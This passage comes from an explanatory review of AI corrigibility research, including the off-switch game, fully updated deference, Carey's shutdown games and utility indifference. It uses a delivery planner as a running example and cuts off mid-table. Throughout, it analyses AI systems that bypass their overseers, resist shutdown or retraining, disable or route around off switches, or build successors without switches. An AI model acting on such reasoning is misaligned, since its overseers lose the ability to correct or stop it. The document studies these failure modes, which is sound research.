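More recent work tries to identify which listed attributes the evidence covers poorly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that people demonstrating a task keep some attributes steady and let others vary. Someone carrying coffee might hold the cup upright every time but pass the laptop at varying distances. An ordinary learner infers from the variation that the laptop doesn't matter, but the person may have been too busy with the cup to pay attention to it.

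The method measures how much each attribute varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a robot either pursued or ignored that attribute. It then estimates which set of attributes the person most probably neglected. The robot tells the person what it is unsure about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that attribute in mind. If the person still lets the distance vary, she is probably indifferent to it. In a simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, the method inferred people's objectives significantly better with these targeted requests than with random requests or with more demonstrations alone.

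In a later method from the same researchers, the robot asks people to choose between two movements, which is easier than giving another demonstration. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Asking Smarter Questions* that a robot that starts from what the demonstrations taught it also starts from their errors, and must use its first few questions to correct them. Their robot therefore keeps what it learned about attributes that the person handled consistently and discards what it learned about the neglected ones. It assumes a weight near zero for attributes that a language model classifies as irrelevant to the task.

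In simulations that each began with ten demonstrations, this reset improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the reset and an explanation of what to focus on each improved the learned objective, and each worked better when combined with the other.

A reset like this removes false certainty only about attributes on the list. Both methods assume that somebody has supplied the candidates, so neither could add noise to the delivery planner's list. Even if noise were on the list, the language model might rate it irrelevant to deliveries, and the planner would then start with a weight near zero for it. When the later method directs people to focus on certain attributes, it also assumes that their answers carry no information about the others, so the owner's answers would never correct the mistake about noise.

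The system can also mistake an attribute that hardly varied in the demonstrations for one the owner deliberately controlled. If every available route had been equally loud, the owner would have seemed to be carefully keeping the noise steady.

### Giving evidence less weight

Designers can also assume that the model is somewhat wrong and make the system learn more slowly from everything. They do this by raising the probability of the evidence to a power η, called the learning rate:

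posterior probability ∝ prior probability × (probability of the evidence under that hypothesis)^η

This is Bayes' rule if η is 1, and the system never learns if η is 0. If η is a quarter, the delivery planner's odds of 65,536 to 1 become 16 to 1, so it would be about 94 per cent sure of cost instead of more than 99.99 per cent.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that ordinary updating can need this kind of repair even in a standard statistical problem. The learner predicted a number from up to 50 variables, of which only four mattered. It assumed the random error had the same spread everywhere. In one experiment this was true, and the learner did very well. In another, half of the data points had no error and the other half had twice the usual variance, so the average variance was unchanged.

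Although the error-free points lay exactly where the correct formula predicted, the learner favoured formulas full of irrelevant variables, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. It recovered only with a very large dataset, and needed even more data when there were 100 variables to choose from.

The inference went wrong because a blend of many bad formulas can imitate a pattern that no single formula can express. The bad formulas agree at the error-free points and disagree elsewhere, so their average is confident at those points and vague at the others, which matches the data. Bayes' rule therefore favors the blend, and the posterior doesn't settle on the correct formula.

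Grünwald and van Ommen's repair, SafeBayes, chooses the learning rate from the data. For each candidate rate, it goes through the observations in order and computes the posterior from the earlier ones. It then measures how badly a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would, on average, predict the next observation. It picks the rate with the lowest total error. The usual Bayesian approach, which scores the hypotheses' blended prediction, tends to pick a rate close to 1 because the blend predicts well even when the individual hypotheses don't.

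SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the assumption about errors was false, and only slightly worse when it was true. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the false assumption to cause trouble, and that further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar trouble.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, used simulated data to test four other methods of setting the learning rate. They checked how often ranges meant to contain the best-fitting value 95 per cent of the time did contain it. When the model was only slightly wrong, all four methods generally did well. When the spread of the errors depended strongly on the inputs, only a method by Syring and Martin reached 95 per cent. That method is designed to reach the stated percentage, by resampling the data many times and adjusting the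 rate until the ranges are right. Martin helped to invent it, and it has no formal proof behind it.

Another test estimated how much a medical measurement must improve before patients feel better. None of the four methods worked when the model was badly wrong, and even with a milder error, the ranges became less reliable as the amount of data grew. Replacing the model with one that estimated the threshold directly helped, and Syring and Martin's method reached 95 per cent again.

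A lower learning rate delays the delivery planner's certainty but doesn't prevent it. At a rate of a quarter, the odds reach 65,536 to 1 again after 80 nights of similar choices. The lower rate also slows down learning the truth. A planner that gave quiet a prior of 1 per cent would be 99.3 per cent sure of it after the first 20 nights with Bayes' rule, but only about 15 per cent sure at the lower rate. If quiet isn't on the planner's list of hypotheses, even a perfectly calibrated planner will eventually become certain of cost. Calibration concerns how sure the planner should be about which hypothesis fits best, and the best-fitting hypothesis can still be the wrong objective.

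### Errors that pass every check

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the burn-in test has assumptions of its own. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of the assistance game.) Carey imagines a robot that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. A person repeatedly chooses the good one. The robot predicts the choice correctly every time and passes the test, but carries out the bad one whenever it acts for itself. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

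The delivery planner might make this mistake if its map treated the ring road and an old service lane past the houses as one road. Every time the owner chose the ring road, the planner would record a correct prediction. Once it took over, it might send the van down the lane.

Carey concludes that a system that detects only some kinds of error remains vulnerable to the others. To check for every kind, the designers would have to foresee every important mistake in the prior, the objective, the list of actions and the program. If they could do that, they would have little need for the check.

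Designers can partly address this by comparing the planner's predictions with a record that doesn't depend on its categories, such as the van's satellite log, which would show the lane and the ring road as different places. Combining checks that fail in different ways also helps. The count over 200 nights catches a misfit that the burn-in test misses, and a single request for the industrial estate would stand out in the burn-in test even though it would hardly affect the count.

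These checks can't rule out an error that nobody thought to look for. Failing one is therefore a good reason for a system to defer more, but passing is a much weaker reason for it to defer less. Carey proposes that shutdown, the most important correction, should not rely on the system's model. It would instead be handled by a small, separate module that programmers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

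## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

The delivery planner still has to get flour to the bakery by four in the morning, however many checks it passes. Each night it can send the van by the route it rates best, ask the owner first, or leave the van in the depot. The right choice depends on how sure the planner should be of the owner's objective and how far it can rely on her answer.

### The off-switch game

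Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a very simple version of this choice. A robot is considering an action and doesn't know its value to a person, U. The robot has three possible moves:

- It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

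The robot wants whatever is best for the person, so they share the same payoff. Its incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U. A rational person allows it if U is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch, so waiting keeps the good outcomes and removes the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' first theorem says that the incentive is then

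Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}

The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Neither can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

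Waiting can be the best option only because the person's decision gives the robot information about U. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event unrelated to U, waiting could never be better than both acting and switching itself off.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the city opens a tunnel, and the planner estimates a 90 per cent chance that using it is worth +10 to the owner and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Sending the van through is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the planner asks first and the owner always answers correctly, she stops the van if the tunnel is a bad idea, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

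The table also shows what happens if the planner is surer about the tunnel, or if the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer.

| Probability that the tunnel is good | Act | Wait, she never errs | Wait, she errs 1% of the time | Wait, she errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 8.89 | 6.80 |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 9.89 | 7.99 |

When the planner is 99.9 per cent confident, asking an infallible owner gains only 0.02, so acting is better if the drawbacks of asking outweigh that gain. If she errs even 1 per cent of the time, the planner does better to bypass her, because she would block a good plan far more often than she would prevent a bad one. At that error rate, bypassing her becomes the better choice above about 99.5 per cent confidence. The planner has been assuming that she errs one time in five, so it would bypass her even at 90 per cent confidence.

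Now suppose the tunnel is worth +10 if she cares about cost and −20 if she cares about speed. After 20 nights, the planner had reached odds of 65,536 to 1 in favor of her caring about cost. At those odds, it would bypass her if it estimated that she made more than about one mistake in 33,000 decisions.

The problem is even worse in the month without a toll, when the road past the houses is a good choice under both of the planner's hypotheses. The planner then has no incentive to ask, even if it considers cost and speed equally likely to be the objective. If it thinks the owner might wrongly say no, it has an incentive not to ask. Uncertainty about the objective leads to deference only if the action would be bad under some of the possible objectives.

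### Why the incentive vanishes

A fixed error rate is a crude assumption, since people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model a noisily rational person with the formula

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The owner makes more mistakes when β is larger. If β is 5, the owner allows a tunnel worth +10 about 88 per cent of the time and one worth −20 about 2 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth 7.89 at the planner's original 90 per cent confidence, which is still better than acting. If β is 10, waiting is worth 6.34, so the planner should act.

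When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value. The first term is the benefit of the person's knowledge. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot becomes certain, σ² falls to zero and only the possible loss remains. A robot that is certain therefore has a reason to defer only if it thinks the person never errs.

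An AI system is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has the right destination, and showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But a car that was certain of the wrong destination could use the same reasoning to keep an adult from switching it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that each received a noisy indication of what a customer wanted. The robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened their incentive to defer but reduced the value they produced, especially when they had many actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that agents will be hard to correct if they are overconfident and ineffective if they are underconfident.

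They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the planner could learn the owner's wishes from her emails, it might do better to disable the switch, read the emails and decide for itself. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many rounds, in which a system learns from rewards when to act and when to ask. Its deference depends on those rewards having taught it to ask at the right times, rather than on uncertainty about the objective.

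### Two reasons a system might not defer

The argument for deference assumes that asking is a way to learn and that learning is valuable. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, challenges both assumptions.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. His proof assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Neth argues that AI systems may not meet these conditions. Designers may want a system that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and such a system can prefer to avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in many realistic problems, and a system that knows it might update wrongly can have a reason to turn down free information.

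Neth's second objection applies even to a system that values learning, because what it learns may not be the person's actual preference. Neth adapts an example of Russell's, in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking an infallible Alice is worth 40.5, since there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, and in those cases it is worth 45 on average. But her answer could be misleading, because she is mistaken, lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob should book without asking.

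Listening to Alice is different from deferring to her. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, asking would never leave him worse off in expectation. But he would book the hotel whatever she said if the error rate were 2 per cent.

Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore an unreliable answer if he starts with sensible probabilities, but points out that the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers from specifying the objective correctly. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. The delivery planner's prior, for example, leaves out quiet, so the planner treats the owner's objection to the toll road as a mistake.

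The objection shows that deference can fail, but not how often. Neth argues that misleading statements about preferences are common enough to make failure a real possibility, and that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible.

### The cost of a question

Even a useful answer may not be worth interrupting someone for. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) calculates when a robot arm that has failed at a task, for example by dropping an object, should act on its own diagnosis and when it should first ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair followed by the right one carries 11, and a question carries 3. The person's answer is correct 80 per cent of the time, unhelpful 15 per cent and wrong 5 per cent.

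If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average costs are

- acting: 11 − 10p
- asking: 6 − 1.5p

Asking is the better choice when p is below about 0.59. The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for asking is only 1 and falls to 0.24 if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna recommend using the robot's measured accuracy for p, not its stated confidence, which did not predict correctness in the AI models they tested. This would help the delivery planner, which is almost certain that the objective is cost. Its best guess matched the owner's choice on only 14 nights out of 20. If the planner uses 70 per cent as the probability that its choice is right, and the payoffs are still +10 and −20, acting is worth 1, while asking is worth 4.4 even if the owner answers wrongly one time in five. The planner's accuracy on ordinary nights may still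 be a poor estimate of its accuracy in the month without a toll.

When several systems need the same person, each question also delays the others. The owner might have one system planning deliveries, another ordering stock and a third arranging shifts. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. Each agent can submit a question, search its records for the answer, or get on with work that doesn't depend on it.

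Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is an even chance that the answer is in the records, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25 per cent chance of success, but after three failures, the fourth has a chance below 6 per cent. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits for a reply.

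Wang and colleagues show that ranking each agent's question separately can't always give the best order, because the best choice depends on all the questions waiting. Their method estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In simulations, its average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask.

Their agents register that they lack some information, and the answers they receive are always correct. But a planner that has become certain of the wrong objective doesn't register that anything is missing, so it has no question to ask.

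### Choosing what to ask about

One solution is to require permission for any side effect that the person hasn't already approved. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh sort the features of the world into those the agent may change, those it must leave alone and those it is unsure about. The agent treats the uncertain ones as forbidden until the person says otherwise.

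Asking about every uncertain feature would be tedious. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and its possible routes involve dirtying a carpet, moving a box or opening a door. It can skip questions about a box that no efficient route would move, because the answer wouldn't change its plan. If it can ask about only a few of the remaining features, it chooses the questions with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse the robot ends up than if it had asked the best alternative questions.

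Suppose the delivery planner already has permission for a route worth 2 and needs permission for three others. The route past the houses is worth 10, one across a farmer's yard is worth 7, and one that involves brightening the street lamps is worth 4. It can ask about only one.

| Question | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| May the van pass the houses? | She says no, but would have allowed the yard | 7 − 2 = 5 |
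| May the van cross the yard? | She says no, but would have allowed the houses | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| May the planner brighten the lamps? | She says no, but would have allowed the houses | 10 − 2 = 8 |

The planner therefore asks about the houses. In simulations with ten carpets that a robot might dirty, Zhang and colleagues' method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when there were many relevant features and the robot could ask about only some of them.

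In that version, the robot already has a safe plan and is trying to improve on it. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that has no safe plan and must find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. For example, the robot might need permission to leave before midnight and to use either a bus lane or a private yard. If the chance of approval is 50 per cent for leaving early and 60 per cent for each of the others, the robot should ask about leaving early first, because a refusal would rule out both routes. This order takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 if the robot starts with the bus lane and always asks next for the relevant permission the owner is most likely to grant.

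With this approach, the system may take up a lot of the person's time, or do nothing, to avoid changes that nobody minds. It also protects only the features on the list. If noise isn't on the list, the planner doesn't count it as uncertain, so it neither avoids making noise nor asks about it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) gives the example of an agent whose model leaves out a rug, so the agent may push a box across the rug and dirty it without registering a side effect. The proposed remedies are to learn from people's feedback and to change the agent's surroundings.

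### Planning for the worst plausible case

A system can also act more cautiously without asking. The simplest cautious rule is to choose the action whose worst possible result is best. If leaving the van in the depot is worth 0 under every hypothesis, and delivering the flour is worth −1 under one hypothesis and 100 under all the others, a system following this rule leaves the van in the depot.

A planner that minimises its maximum regret sends the van out, because the most it can regret is 1 if it delivers and 100 if it doesn't. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two rules for a system that is still asking about its reward. The regret rule did much better, but the paper measured success by regret, which favours that rule. The regret rule is also less protective, since a planner using it would still send the van if delivering might be worth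 −60.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) keeps the worst-case rule but applies it only to plausible hypotheses. Each hypothesis predicts what will happen after an action and how much reward will follow. The agent adds hypotheses in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across these hypotheses.

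Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it can defer to a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random from its beliefs. It is more likely to defer if, under these hypotheses, the mentor would do much better than the agent's own cautious plan. It always defers if every plan it could choose has a worst-case value of zero.

Planning for the worst case can protect things nobody thought to name. Suppose nobody has ever brightened the street lamps. One hypothesis is that everything will carry on as usual until somebody does, and then all reward will stop forever. This fits the past exactly as well as the truth does. If the planner considers this hypothesis, brightening the lamps has a worst-case value of zero, so the planner does something else or defers.

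Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever causing a given unprecedented event on its own initiative is at most

(1 − b) / (c × w)

Here b is the share of belief that the agent covers, w is the prior probability of the truth, and c is the prior probability of the hypothesis that the event ends all reward, divided by w. The event must be simple enough for the agent's hypotheses to detect. If w is 1 per cent and c is 0.1, the agent must cover 99.999 per cent of its belief to keep the risk to 1 per cent. If w is one in a million and c is still 0.1, it must cover 99.9999999 per cent. Having the mentor make the decisions for a long period before the agent takes over can help by raising the probability of the truth.

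If the truth isn't in the hypothesis space, w is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. A pessimistic planner that considers only cost and speed as possible objectives would still use the road past the houses when the toll is suspended, because that road is both the cheapest and the fastest. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by allowing an enormous set of hypotheses, such as every world a computer could simulate, but no practical system could do the calculations.

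The theorem also applies only to events that have never happened before. The owner once took the toll road by mistake on an ordinary night, so this kind of pessimism wouldn't necessarily stop the planner from taking it every night. The agent also avoids new things whether they would be welcome or harmful. In the long run, though, it does at least as well as its mentor and defers less and less often.

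### Putting a limit on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses pessimism only to decide which actions to block. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a threshold. It uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible, rather than an average over all the theories that fit the data.

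Suppose the planner has three theories about using the road past the houses.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 80% |

The average probability of harm is about 1 per cent, so a guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold would allow the trip if it used the average. It would block the trip if it used the worst plausible theory and counted C as plausible.

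Bengio and colleagues count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all likelier theories. C's share is 1 per cent, so it counts if α is 0.5 per cent but not if α is 5 per cent. They prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail's estimate will never be below the true probability of harm. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.05 per cent.

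They tested this with a simulated agent that chose among ten actions with unknown rewards and "exploded" if a reward was too high. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent exploded often. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average. Bengio and colleagues say that limiting how overcautious such a guardrail becomes is still an open problem.

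If the true theory is not among those the planner considers, the bound no longer holds, and the theories that fit the data best may badly underestimate the harm. If all of the planner's theories treat noise as harmless, for example, taking the highest of their estimates doesn't help. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the world, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.

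The guardrail can also fail to distinguish harm from the record of harm. The theories "the van woke somebody" and "somebody complained" predict the same data as long as everyone who wakes up complains. A small enough α keeps both theories under consideration. But if people who wake up stop complaining, the data will favour the theory that only complaints matter.

### Deciding what to delegate

The owner can also choose which decisions the planner may make. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate to a system whose values may differ from her own.

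A person will be willing to delegate every possible decision to a system only if she trusts it completely, even if they share the same values. This means that whenever she learns that the system expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must expect the same. If their values might differ, those values must also be almost perfectly aligned. The owner can't trust the planner like this, because she can't tell from its high estimate of a route whether the neighbours will sleep.

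Delegating a limited set of decisions requires much less. A system with somewhat different values can still be the better choice if it knows more than the person or can do things she can't. On ordinary nights the cheap route is also the quiet one, so the owner loses little by letting the planner choose and may gain from its knowledge of the traffic.

Herrmann and colleagues add that delegation can change which decisions a system faces. The owner judged the planner on its choices between two roads. If she also lets it control departure times and street lamps, it will face decisions she has never seen it make.

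## Keeping a system correctable after it has become certain

In the month without a toll, the owner of the delivery firm learns that the van has been waking her neighbours, and she wants to switch the planner off. By then the planner is almost certain that she cares about cost. If it deferred to her only because she had better information about its objective, it no longer has much reason to let her switch it off. A route planner can't stop her from uninstalling it, but a more capable system might be able to. Designers can try to ensure that such a system is right by the time it becomes certain, or they can look for a reason for it to accept correction even when it is certain.

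### When a system has learned all it expects to learn

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The original statement, Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, starts with a system that considers three objectives equally likely. It also believes that people, left to themselves, get fairly good results as measured by whichever objective is right. The system begins to pursue the first objective, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that this objective is wrong.

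Scott Alexander retells the example in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), with blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples as the three objectives. Once the system has ruled out blue paperclips, it can guess between the other two and be right half the time, or make half of each and be certain of half the best possible result. If people would achieve more than half of the best result without the system, shutting down is the best of these options. With a thousand equally likely and incompatible objectives left, people would only need to achieve more than a thousandth of the best result for shutting down to be the best option, so a very uncertain system seems to have a strong reason to defer.

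Even then, the system's reason to shut down depends on what people would do. Arbital notes that if the only two possible objectives are paperclips and staples, a universe filled half with each probably scores better on average than anything people would plausibly do, because people don't want much of either. The system would then have no reason to shut down.

The larger problem is that the system can also avoid being shut down, learn which objective is right, and then pursue it. Suppose people would achieve 60 per cent of the best result.

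| What the system does | Average result, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Guesses between red paperclips and yellow staples | 50% |
| Makes half of each | 50% |
| Shuts down and leaves it to people | 60% |
| Stays on, learns the answer, then acts on it | Up to 100% |

The off-switch game leaves out the option of using other sources of information, so *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts the lack of such sources as a condition for deference.

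The problem can appear before the system finishes learning. If the system can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off in the meantime.

Making the objective impossible to learn by observation would probably not keep a system correctable. The system defers only if it believes that people do well by the right objective, and in that case it can learn the objective by watching them. If people would behave the same way under every remaining objective, their behaviour must be fairly good for all of them, and the system can probably find something even better for all. If nothing could ever resolve the uncertainty, the system will average over the remaining objectives and act as if its objective were fixed.

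The same incentives apply to changes in how the system learns. Suppose the owner asks the designers to add noise to the planner's list of attributes. The planner is evenly split between cost and speed, and in the month without a toll it scores the road past the houses at 10 under both. With noise on the list, it might choose the ring road, which it currently scores at 6 under both. It estimates that this would lower the score by 4 a night, so it has a reason to prevent the change even though it is still unsure of its objective.

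To accept correction for the reason people want to correct it, a system would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong however much it learns. This is hard to arrange, because a system that learns it has made a mistake normally corrects the mistake and then trusts the new conclusion. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people extremely well, has told him that whichever city he chooses will be the wrong one. Decision theorists disagree about what he should do, and it isn't clear that any of their answers would help build a correctable machine.

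### Whether a system that learned well should keep deferring

Russell doesn't think a system that stops deferring has necessarily gone wrong. In an exchange with Yudkowsky published by Astral Codex Ten, he objects that the paperclip example describes a system completely certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every objective except office supplies. He adds that if the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, people still get at least 99.9 per cent of the value they would otherwise have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

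He also questions the option of staying on to learn. Continuing to observe is itself an action that might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the system is sure that people would allow this, it has a reason to ask them about it too. The argument against deference therefore works only if staying on is guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky replies that a system stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is completely certain. He believes that under any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write, the system's average objective at that point would be so far from what people want that maximising it would destroy everything they value. A perfect rule would produce what he calls an aligned sovereign, a machine that nobody needed to correct. But that machine still wouldn't let anyone correct it, even to add a line of code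 the programmers had left out.

Russell and Yudkowsky agree on more than this suggests. Russell compares a rule for learning preferences to an algorithm for square roots, which is real progress over guessing each root. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning what people want is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of what they want. Alexander concludes that they disagree about whether the system could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

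Russell's 0.1 per cent measures how much value people lose, which can be very different from how much of the objective is missing. In the earlier example with low cost, speed and quiet, halving the weight on quiet did little harm, while leaving quiet out made the possible loss unlimited. An objective that includes 999 of the 1,000 things people care about might look 0.1 per cent wrong and still lead to disaster.

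Ivan Vendrov, who works on AI alignment, argues that fully updated deference is not a strong objection to uncertainty about objectives. In his view, Yudkowsky's example combines two problems. The first is that the system gives the true objective a probability of zero, which anyone who favours this approach already regards as a fatal mistake. The second is that the system refuses to be shut down. Vendrov argues that if the system does consider the true objective possible, its refusal harms people only when it is wrong that shutting it down would be bad for them, and the fault then lies in its beliefs.

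Vendrov accepts that a very capable system could have false beliefs. A bug could cause them, but bugs threaten almost every approach to alignment. He is more worried that developers will select systems for getting things done rather than for having accurate beliefs, so that well-calibrated systems lose out to their competitors. He claims that the main difficulties with uncertainty about objectives are the prior and this competition, but he doesn't claim that the approach will work.

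Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, answered that many researchers aren't willing to set the prior aside. They became interested in correctable systems because they expect the prior to be wrong, or expect human behaviour to leave the objective ambiguous however much data there is. They had hoped correctability would save them from solving those problems. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty alone can't save them from this work, because the designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer given unlimited data.

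According to Christiano, Russell thinks the procedure may never be right in that limit, but that cognitive science might advance fast enough that designers always have a procedure good enough for the systems of the day. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI does much of the cognitive science. He also thinks a system could plausibly learn the narrower lesson that people want to be able to correct it, in which case fully updated deference wouldn't be a big problem.

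Vendrov's argument is correct given its assumptions, but it doesn't help the owner of the delivery firm. The planner's prior excludes quiet, the checks on its assumptions can miss this, and she still needs to be able to switch the planner off.

### Carey's shutdown games

Carey examines a different error in a series of simple games. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct, and the system treats the person's orders as evidence about it.

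In 90 per cent of cases the system has the right formula. In the other 10 per cent a programmer has made a sign error, and the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Its uncertainty about θ is correct, but the risky action looks better for both values of θ, so no order can change its choice. In half of these cases, or 5 per cent of the total, the person loses 50, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9 to the average, and the person loses on average whatever orders they give.

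Carey then adds a point at which the person can order the system to shut down.

| Version of the game | What the faulty system does when θ is 1 | Can the person expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The system decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| A built-in response shuts it down when ordered | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The response is built in, but the system can route around the point where it applies | Routes around it | No |
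| The system also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down | No, because a working system shuts down too |
| Shutting down earns whatever the system expected from carrying on, and routing around costs a little | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| The same, but routing around gains a little | Routes around it | No |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the person always orders the safe action, and orders a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. A working system then produces 1 and a faulty one produces 0.

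Carey invented the numbers, and the result depends on them. Without any shutdown order, a person who used their knowledge of θ would gain about 1.45 on average from all the cases except the disastrous 5 per cent, so the game would be worth playing if the loss from the disaster were less than about 29. The games show that correct uncertainty about one quantity doesn't protect against a mistake elsewhere in the program, and that a built-in response helps only while the system has no reason to avoid it. They don't show how often real systems contain such errors.

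The rest of the system must therefore have no incentive to remove or ignore the separate shutdown module that Carey proposes, and should have some small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within an assistance game but doesn't give an example.

### Making shutdown worth as much as carrying on

The last two rows of the table illustrate utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010. The designers add a correcting term to the system's objective that makes shutting down worth exactly as much as the system expected to get by continuing. If the planner expects to get 10 by continuing, it also gets 10 for being switched off. It therefore has nothing to gain by resisting shutdown, even if it is certain of the wrong objective.

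The designers don't have to know the true objective, but they must calculate the compensation at the right point. In Carey's simple version, the compensation equals the value the system expects once it has reached the point where an order can stop it. The system can still compare reaching that point with avoiding it, so it would dismantle its off switch if it could reuse the parts for something worth 0.1. For the same reason, it could also build another system without a switch.

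The compensation could instead match what the system would expect if it avoided shutdown. The system would then be exactly indifferent, and its objective wouldn't determine what it does. A rule to obey the person in every tie wouldn't help much, because every decision that affects the chance of a shutdown would be a tie, and the system would defer on all of them.

A system that is indifferent to correction also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to be honest with the people who might use it. *The Veto Variable* still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem.

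### Ranking deference above the task

Another approach designs the system to prioritize accepting correction over doing its job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five separate scores and adds them with weights that make the safety scores dominate. Suppose the task score runs from −10 to 10, and every change that counts as irreversible lowers the caution score by at least 0.5. These weights would then satisfy Nayebi's conditions.

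| Rank | What the score rewards | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for permission instead of acting or switching itself off | 73 |
| 2 | Keeping the off switch working | 43 |
| 3 | Telling the truth | 42 |
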